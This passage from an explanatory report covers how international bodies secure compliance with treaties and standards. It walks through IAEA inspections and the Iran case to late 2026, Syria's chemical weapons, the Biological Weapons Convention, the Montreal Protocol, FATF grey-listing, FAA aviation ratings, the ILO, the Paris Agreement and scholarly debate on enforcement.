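| Iraq | Inspectors found a secret enrichment programme after the 1991 Gulf War | About two months | The Council, which had already imposed sanctions, condemned the breach | Inspectors dismantled the programme in the 1990s |
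| Romania | A new government disclosed its predecessor's plutonium experiment in 1992 | Months | None | Resolved |
| North Korea | Samples taken in 1992 did not match its declaration | Under a year | The Council urged it to comply, and imposed sanctions only after a nuclear test in 2006 | It left the treaty in 2003 and has nuclear weapons |
| Libya | The government gave up a secret programme in December 2003 | Under three months | None, and the Board praised its cooperation | Libya let other countries remove the equipment |
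| Iran | An exile group revealed two secret sites in 2002 | Three and a half years, then 15 months after a new finding in 2025 | UN sanctions from 2006, suspended under the 2015 agreement and restored in 2025 | Unresolved |
| Syria | Israel bombed a reactor in 2007, and the United States published intelligence about it in 2008 | About three years | The Council took no action | A new government cooperated after 2024 |

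Ordinary safeguards inspections exposed the original deception in only one of these cases, North Korea's. The others came to light through exiles, spies, a war or the government's own disclosure. Inspectors were much better at confirming a breach once they knew where to look, though in Syria's case this took many years. *Syria*, a British statement to the Board (Farrey, 2026), credits the agency with establishing that the Assad government had built an undeclared reactor, and supports taking Syria off the Board's regular agenda.

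Referral itself did little to end these breaches. Romania and Libya had already confessed, Iraq had lost a war, and Syria cooperated only after rebels overthrew its government. North Korea resisted and built nuclear weapons. Any member may lawfully withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, though governments still dispute whether North Korea followed this procedure. The table understates what safeguards achieve because it leaves out countries that never tried to cheat for fear that inspectors would catch them.

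### Iran from 2002 to the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Iran had not necessarily broken the rules by failing to report the construction at Natanz, because the original Code 3.1 still applied to Iran. But inspectors then found that it had hidden uranium imports and enrichment experiments for years.

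The IAEA Board held off referring Iran to the UN Security Council while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. In late 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol without ratifying it. Iran restarted part of the programme in August 2005. The Board found it in non-compliance that September and referred it in February 2006. Iran responded that month by ceasing to apply the protocol, and inspectors lost the access the protocol had given them.

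The UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed several rounds of sanctions from December 2006 to 2010. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, to about 19,000 by 2013. American and European restrictions on its oil sales and banks, which tightened sharply in 2012, did more than the UN sanctions to bring it to serious negotiations.

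Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. In return, other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

The agreement also set a time limit for disputes over access. If the agency wanted to visit a suspicious site, it had 14 days to settle the matter with Iran. A commission of the eight parties then had seven days, and five votes were enough to decide. Iran had three days to carry out the decision, which made

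14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days.

Iran, Russia and China together could not outvote the other five, which were the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU.

Under the snapback provision of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, any other country in the deal could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could not veto their return because no vote was needed to restore them, and any permanent member that wanted them back could veto a resolution to keep them lifted.

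The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the nuclear deal, including for about a year after the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then began exceeding those limits step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and the agency lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. Two months later Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

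### The finding, the strikes and the return of sanctions

Inspectors had meanwhile found uranium traces at undeclared places in Iran. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. On 12 June 2025, after years of unanswered questions, the Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to cooperate over the traces.

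Iran told the IAEA the same day about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June.

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, or 98 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for

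440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs,

if Iran enriched it further and built the weapons. Grossi has also spoken of as many as ten, while stressing that this does not mean Iran has a bomb.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

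France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in late August. On 9 September, before the 30 days were up, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned on 27 September. Inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn, but not to the bombed ones. When the Board demanded more information in November, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

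Russia and China could not stop snapback, as its drafters had intended. But it did not make Iran comply, partly because the two countries refuse to recognise the restored sanctions. Russia argues that the UN measures ended when the resolution behind the 2015 agreement expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The sanctions had returned three weeks earlier, but Russia also considers snapback itself illegal.

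### Iran in late 2026

In early 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to check the material, and Iran refused. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting later resumed.

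In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments list five Board meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which members put off referring Iran, although the statute obliged them to report the breach. The governments say this patience brought no improvement. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 for referral, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining.

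When the Board referred Iran in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action on the new referral unlikely because Russia and China condemned it. Eight days after the Board's vote, the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of a UN panel meant to monitor the restored sanctions. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the panel had never started work because its appointment required consensus and the Council had failed for a year to agree on its members. The United States accuses Russia and China of hiding their own dealings with Iran. France is considering a separate monitoring group outside the Council, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended the panel on North Korea.

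In November Grossi told the Board that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The agency still did not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

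Iran's foreign ministry said in September that what others call non-compliance "stems from" the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That cannot be true of the June 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct since 2019 and came before the attacks. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, but the agency sees no technical obstacle. The June 2025 attacks left 13 declared facilities untouched, yet inspectors reached only Bushehr in the spring of 2026. Iran has some reason to fear that information about its uranium's location could help someone bomb it. It has offered to resume inspections as part of a wider diplomatic deal.

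### Did inspection fail?

One could conclude that accurate inspection is of little use. The agency had correctly measured Iran's stock and reported Iran's failures, and war followed the Board's finding within a day. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded about two weeks later and found no such programme either.

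The usual reply is that the IAEA's job is to establish facts, and enforcement is up to governments. The agency never reported that Iran was building a bomb, and in June 2025 Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. He also reminded the Board that, according to the agency's resolutions, armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. By this standard, the inspectors did their job in both countries, and the failures were political.

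That is a fair judgement of the inspectors, but the two functions affect each other in practice. A government accepts inspection partly because it expects a clean report to protect it, and Iraq's nearly clean report in 2003 did not protect Iraq. It also expects that what it shows inspectors will not be used to choose targets. Iran's law suspending cooperation with inspectors was a direct response to the strikes. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it discloses has little to gain from disclosure.

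Iranian officials said in late 2025 that the country was no longer enriching uranium because the strikes had damaged its plants too badly. Inspectors could not have stopped the enrichment, and without the attacks Iran might have kept adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded the increase. But because of the attacks, outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of the programme. The IAEA normally checks this kind of uranium about once a month, but by November 2026 it had not verified Iran's stock for 17 months.

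Iran's record from 2016 to 2018 is the best evidence that inspection can support compliance. Iran expected economic relief if it kept the limits and renewed sanctions if it did not, and the other parties used the inspectors' reports to judge which it deserved. The arrangement worked but was fragile, because accurate reports could not replace the promised relief, much of which Iran lost when the United States left.

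### Syria's chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger inspection powers than the IAEA, at least on paper. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stockpiles and destroy them under supervision. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only within 12 hours. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear that inspectors would find nothing or that the other country would demand an inspection in return.

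Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of force. In August of that year, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and materials for making them, and the last of these left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. This success depended on an American threat, Russian pressure and inspectors who could confirm what left.

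But Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts raised 26 issues with it over the following decade, and 19 were still unresolved at the end of 2024. Syrian forces also kept using chlorine, and sometimes sarin. In April 2020 the OPCW's investigation team, which member states had created to get around a Russian veto, concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

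The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and resolve the open questions, but Syria did not comply. In April 2021, eight years after the attack near Damascus, the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and to sit on the Executive Council. This was the first time the organisation had punished a member this way.

The suspension apparently changed little. The Assad government kept denying everything and left the gaps in its declaration. The attacks that investigators have attributed to it all came before the suspension, so the suspension can't be why they stopped. By then the government was winning the war, and the United States, Britain and France had launched missiles at its chemical sites in 2018. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit places its predecessor had never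 declared. The old findings were useful then because they had given the inspectors a list of questions.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or possessing biological weapons, but it created no body to check compliance. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, though many do not. A small support unit in Geneva collects the reports but has no power to verify them.

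The Soviet Union, one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not establish the cause for more than a decade. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Most of what other governments knew about the wider programme came from defectors. The convention had no inspectors, so its members had no routine way to establish that a breach had happened.

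The physical properties of nuclear and chemical weapons make it easier for the IAEA and the OPCW to detect cheating. Enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised equipment. Inspectors can weigh the enriched uranium, and particles left behind can reveal secret work years later. Nerve agents break down into chemicals that laboratories can often identify. Biological agents are much harder to account for, because someone can destroy a stock and regrow it from a small sample, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. AI model weights pose a similar problem because they are easy to copy.

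Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The argument has some force, because a weapons programme can easily pass for ordinary research. But even imperfect inspections would have made a programme on the Soviet scale riskier to run, because it needed dozens of sites and tens of thousands of workers.

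A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia did this in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten council members abstained. Most governments considered the allegation baseless, but the convention had no inspectors to check it.

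## How do international bodies that cannot punish obtain compliance?

International bodies that cannot punish a country can still pay it to comply, publish its failures or give others a reason to stop doing business with it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses both payments and a ban on trade with non-members. Banks and investors reduce their business with countries that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts on its grey list, without being ordered to. A country that fails to meet international aviation standards can lose the right to add flights to the United States. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change rely mainly on reports and embarrassment, which governments find easier to ignore.

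Much of this pressure is conditional access, which means opening trade, finance, technology or airspace only to those who meet a standard. Unlike WTO retaliation, it doesn't require years of litigation over each breach.

### Money and trade under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Every UN member has joined. One reason is the treaty's *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat), which has required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty since 1990. Later amendments extended the ban to other chemicals. A producing country that stayed out therefore lost most of its foreign customers.

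According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade ban was mainly meant to attract members or to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The ban exempted non-members that proved with data that they were meeting the limits.

The treaty's rich members also help developing countries comply by contributing to a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined only after the rich countries had agreed to create it. The fund now also helps countries cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the powerful greenhouse gases that replaced many CFCs. Almost all members bound by the first HFC targets have met them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

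But the fund may not get as much money as it needs. *Rwanda* (allAfrica, 2026) reported an expert panel's estimate that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* describes what happens when a country misses a target. A case can start when another member raises it, the treaty's secretariat notices a problem in the data, or the country reports itself. A committee of ten member countries then looks for "an amicable solution". It can gather information inside the country only if the government invites it. All the members then decide what to do. Their options, listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, start with technical and financial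 help, followed by a formal caution and the suspension of treaty rights, including those on trade and funding.

A government has little reason to hide a problem, because the usual first response is help. In 2025 Israel reported exceeding its 2024 limit for one group of chemicals. In a much larger case, Russia said in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by the deadline at the end of that year. The other members restricted its CFC exports and linked international aid to its progress. Russia objected, but it closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with foreign money.

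### How scientists caught illegal CFC production in China

By 2010 members had reported that they no longer produced CFCs. From 2013, however, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell more slowly than it should have. CFC-11 is a gas used to make insulating foam. NOAA (2021), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains how two scientific networks investigated:

1. Instruments at 13 remote sites measured the worldwide concentration. The scientists knew roughly how fast the gas breaks down, so they could calculate how much was still entering the air.
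2. Two stations in East Asia picked up plumes of polluted air with unusually high levels of CFC-11.
3. Computer models of the wind traced those plumes back to their source, mainly the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The scientists announced the global increase in 2018. Journalists and environmental campaigners then found Chinese foam makers using the banned gas. Chinese officials told treaty meetings that their inspectors had found only very small amounts compared with what the atmospheric data implied, but they also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production sites, according to idw, a German science news service. Emissions soon fell:

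| Period | Global emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure includes 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, though the true share could be between 30 and 90 per cent. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

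China changed course without any sanction from the treaty's members. It had little reason to protect the foam makers, since legal substitutes existed and the illegal trade brought the country no strategic advantage. The case also shows the value of evidence that can be gathered without the suspect's cooperation. But the public announcement came about five years after the first sign of trouble, and the gas trapped in new foam will leak out for decades.

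### The grey list and the banks

The FATF, which the G7 group of large economies founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. No treaty stands behind it, and it cannot fine a country. A country gets on and off its grey list as follows:

1. Experts from other countries assess its laws and how well they work in practice.
2. If the results are poor, the government usually has a year to fix the most serious problems.
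3. If it makes too little progress, the FATF's members put it on the list. The government commits to an action plan with deadlines.
4. Once the government has completed the plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms are real and likely to last. The members then agree to remove the country.

South Africa joined the FATF's increased-monitoring list in February 2023 and left 32 months later, after completing a 22-item plan. In June 2026 the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

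Many banks respond to a country's grey-listing with extra checks, or drop customers who are no longer worth the trouble. Grey-listing does not oblige them to cut anyone off, but a bank that handles dirty money can face an enormous fine from its own regulator. The damage is greatest when a large international bank stops processing payments for a country's local banks. The European Union also generally puts grey-listed countries on its own high-risk list, which adds to the pressure by making extra checks mandatory.

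Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated the cost. They compared capital inflows to 89 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. Grey-listing reduced inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For a hypothetical economy of $100 billion, that would be

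$100 billion × 0.076 = $7.6 billion.

This figure is surprisingly large for a list that imposes no penalty, and it may be too high. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and statistical controls may not capture all of them. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared countries just on either side of the listing threshold and found a drop of only 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The study also found that inflows recovered by just 40 to 70 per cent after a country left the list, probably because banks that had ended relationships were slow to restore them. This incomplete recovery is unfair to governments that have reformed and weakens the incentive to reform, although the threat of losing the money in the first place remains.

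Critics also consider the list unfair, since the countries on it are mostly poor or middle-income, while much of the world's dirty money passes through rich financial centres. People who send wages home and charities that work in war zones can lose their bank accounts despite doing nothing wrong. Some governments have also used the FATF's standards as an excuse to restrict charities that criticise them. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on countries with larger financial sectors and to give the poorest countries more time. This answers part of the criticism but does little for people who have already lost banking services.

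The FATF treats powerful countries more gently. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest mark for the transparency of company ownership, but never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to disclose their real owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on the grey list or the blacklist, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few members can protect a partner.

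### Aviation audits and access to the American market

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets safety standards for air travel. Since 1999 it has audited whether each country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for checking its airlines. It publishes the results and warns other governments about serious problems, but it cannot ground an airline.

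The FAA, the US aviation regulator, can restrict foreign airlines' access to the American market. It assesses for itself whether a country's aviation authority meets ICAO standards. If the authority meets them, the country is rated Category 1, and its airlines can apply for new US routes and sell seats through American partners, which put their own flight codes on the flights. If it does not, the country is rated Category 2, and its airlines can keep their existing US flights but cannot add any or carry an American partner's code.

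The rating applies to the whole country, so even an excellent airline suffers if its national regulator is weak. This seems unfair, but it gives an airline with money and political influence a strong reason to press its government for better inspectors.

Mexico lost its FAA Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law and strengthening its regulator. In the meantime, its airlines could not add US routes, while American competitors could expand in the same market. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, months after ICAO had publicly flagged a serious safety concern. Thailand had less to lose, because Thai Airways had already ended its only US service that October, as Business Travel News' *FAA* reported. Thailand did not regain its Category 1 rating until 2025, but it dealt with ICAO's concern in 2017, partly because Japan and South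 Korea had also restricted new flights by Thai airlines.

The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) reports that 90 per cent of rated countries are now in Category 1, and presents this as evidence that the programme works. The figure is encouraging, but it leaves out some of the countries with the least reason to improve, because the FAA stops rating countries whose airlines have been absent from the US market for some time. Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* reports that the FAA can now also raise concerns informally with a Category 1 country before starting a new assessment.

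Threatening to cut off market access doesn't work against a country that has already lost it. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft on its own register without the owners' consent, and ICAO warned that this endangered safety oversight. The FAA lowered Russia's safety rating to Category 2 that April, but the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines, so the downgrade took no further access away from them. Russia also lost its seat on ICAO's governing council that year, but it kept flying the aircraft at home and to friendly countries.

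### Shame at the International Labour Organization

The ILO, founded in 1919, brings together governments, employers and trade unions. Members report regularly on the labour conventions they have ratified, and independent experts publish comments on failures to comply. Serious cases can go to a commission of inquiry. If a government ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the organisation recommend whatever action it considers "wise and expedient".

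The ILO has used Article 33 only three times, against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025. It cannot order anyone to act, so in 2000 it asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar, whose army made villagers carry supplies and build roads. Sixteen governments voted against the resolution, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific's *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025). Myanmar accepted a permanent ILO officer in 2002 and a complaints system in 2007, and the ILO lifted its measures in the early 2010s, during the country's political opening. The resolution probably helped, but the United States and the EU were imposing sanctions at the same time.

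The army seized power again in 2021. In its 2025 resolution, the ILO asked members not to enable the junta's abuses, including by supplying weapons, jet fuel or money (Fortify Rights, 2025). Myanmar's labour ministry called the decision politically motivated and said it would not affect any businesses (Eleven Myanmar, *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses*, 2025). The junta is fighting a civil war, which is a more urgent concern for it than its reputation at the ILO.

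Belarus has also refused to comply. An ILO commission of inquiry told it in 2004 to let independent unions operate, and the EU withdrew Belarus's trade preferences in 2007. Belarus dissolved the main independent unions in 2022 and did not restore them after the ILO invoked Article 33. It freed Aliaksandr Yarashuk, the best-known imprisoned union leader, in September 2025 as part of a deal in which the United States eased sanctions on the Belarusian state airline.

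The United States left the ILO in 1977, complaining that the organisation had become too political. It had paid a quarter of the budget, so the ILO had to cut staff and programmes. The United States returned in 1980 after some of its complaints had been addressed. It has still ratified only two of the ILO's ten fundamental conventions, so the other eight do not bind it.

### Letters from the Paris Agreement's committee

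Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own greenhouse gas emissions target, but it must submit a new plan every five years and report on its progress. A committee of twelve experts follows up when documents are missing. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" in *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

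Governments had reason to prefer this approach. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess emissions, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. In 2011, Canada was far above its target and withdrew from the protocol.

In 2025 the Paris Agreement's compliance committee opened 208 cases over missing documents, with some countries responsible for more than one. It contacted 171 countries that had not submitted new climate plans, according to C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026). By July 2026, 45 of the agreement's 194 members had still not submitted one, and by mid-November that number had fallen to 27. C2ES credits the committee, but many governments would have finished their late plans even without its letters, and the annual climate summits gave them another deadline.

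Twelve countries had not answered any of the committee's messages. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that the committee's members disagreed about whether to name them and postponed the decision again. The committee relies on embarrassment, so it uses little of its power when it hesitates to name countries. It also does not judge whether a country's plan is ambitious enough or whether the country has met its target. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, but full implementation of the current plans would still lead to about 2.6°C, according to a draft text from the November 2026 climate summit.

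President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States is the world's second-largest emitter, but the agreement has no penalty for leaving. No other member has left. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to *United States of America* (United Nations, 2026).

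The remaining countries still meet, but they failed to agree on the main pact at the November summit in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) attributes the failure to disputes over fossil fuels and money for poorer countries, which would have divided the summit even with the United States present.

### Which methods depend on one powerful member?

Trump's list did not include the Montreal Protocol, the FATF, ICAO or the ILO, though his review of other bodies continues. If the United States left any of these four, how much it would weaken them depends on who supplies the pressure to comply.

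| Body | Who bears the loss when a country fails | Whose participation matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Chemical makers and importers, and governments that lose funding | Rich donors for the money, and nearly all countries for the trade ban |
| FATF | Banks, businesses and ordinary customers | The United States, because of the dollar, then the EU |
| ICAO with US ratings | The country's airlines | The United States, with the EU and some Asian countries as partial substitutes |
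| ILO | Exporters and their workers, if other countries act | Large trading partners |
| Paris Agreement | Almost nobody | No single country |

A simple calculation shows why a dominant market matters. Let A be the yearly value to a country of access to all foreign markets, s the share of that value in markets that enforce the standard, and C the yearly cost of meeting the standard. A government that weighs only these costs complies if

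s × A > C.

Suppose that market access is worth $10 billion to a country (A) and complying with a standard costs it $2 billion (C). The country will comply if the markets enforcing the standard account for more than 20 per cent of the value of its access. If one large market accounts for 15 per cent and several small ones for another 10, the country risks losing $2.5 billion and complies. If the large market stops enforcing the standard, the country risks only $1 billion, so ignoring the standard costs less than complying. Five markets worth 6 per cent each would be more robust, because if any one of them stopped enforcing the standard, the other four would still put $2.4 billion at risk.

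The American aviation ratings are the clearest case of dependence on one country, since the FAA alone decides them and no equally strong outside pressure applies to the United States. The EU keeps its own list of banned airlines, which would preserve some of the incentive to comply if the FAA lost interest. The FATF depends on the United States more than its wide membership suggests. Many banks fear its list largely because they need to make payments in dollars, and American regulators have imposed some of the largest fines for money laundering and sanctions violations.

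The Montreal Protocol's trade ban is now hard for any one country to undermine, because a country that left would lose trade in the controlled chemicals with almost every other country. The protocol's fund is more vulnerable to the decisions of a few large donors. The Paris Agreement can survive the loss of its most powerful member, but partly because it requires so little of the remaining members. Countries would have far more to lose under a system that certified them for trade in advanced AI chips, but that system would depend on the few countries that control the supply.

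## Do treaties without penalties change what states do?

Treaties without penalties seem to change what some states do, but by much less than their high compliance rates suggest, because governments mostly join treaties they already meant to keep. The best-studied case is a promise to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict foreign payments. Countries that made the promise restricted payments less often than other countries, by 50 percentage points. Estimates of how much of that gap the promise itself caused range from 6 to about 27 points. The largest review of treaties in general found that only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

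### Help or punishment?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait, but they think it is a reasonable starting point. They argue that officials follow the rule because they have little time to recalculate costs and benefits for every decision, and that years of negotiation bring a treaty close to what its members want. Chayes and Chayes also cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy that identified only forty interesting cases in which the country seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment.

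In their view, most apparent breaches result from unclear wording, lack of capacity or the time that large changes take, rather than from defiance. For example, the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed certain radars only on the "periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union arguably complied when it put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. Capacity matters because governments often have to change what others do. A treaty on sulphur dioxide binds governments, but the gas comes from power stations and cars, so each government has to write laws, hire inspectors and control private companies. Even a country that is making progress on this can miss a deadline.

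If these are the real causes of noncompliance, punishment does little good, and sanctions are expensive and hard to organise. Clearer rules, talks, money and technical advice should work better. Political scientists call this view the managerial school, and the Montreal Protocol's compliance committee largely follows it. The approach also worked when the United States and Russia missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. Other members asked for progress reports instead of imposing penalties. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, though few countries could have punished either of them.

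Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states that cannot enforce a demanding treaty may negotiate an easy one and then comply with it almost perfectly. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes even though it has cut most of its rehearsals. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless because she has not noticed that the orchestra now plays easier music.

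A treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment. In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and each values the next period at 95 per cent of the current one. The threat of restoring the full tariffs for two periods can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern should hold wherever each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

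The history of arms control partly supports the view that more demanding treaties need stronger enforcement. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers but let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both had planned. The much more demanding Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had serious compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. Vague wording or a lack of skill cannot explain these excesses. In trade and within the European Union, governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments.

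The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. It set no penalties, yet the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Downs and colleagues suggest that the deep arms treaties of this period reflect the collapse of the Soviet system, but this one was signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. However, each side could check the other's missiles and start building its own again. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of violating it.

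The two schools are mostly right about different treaties. Help is useful when a government wants the result but lacks the means to achieve it, but it does little to stop a government that expects to gain by cheating. Neither school's approach helps if the rule itself is too weak. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

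### The IMF promise and the countries that made it

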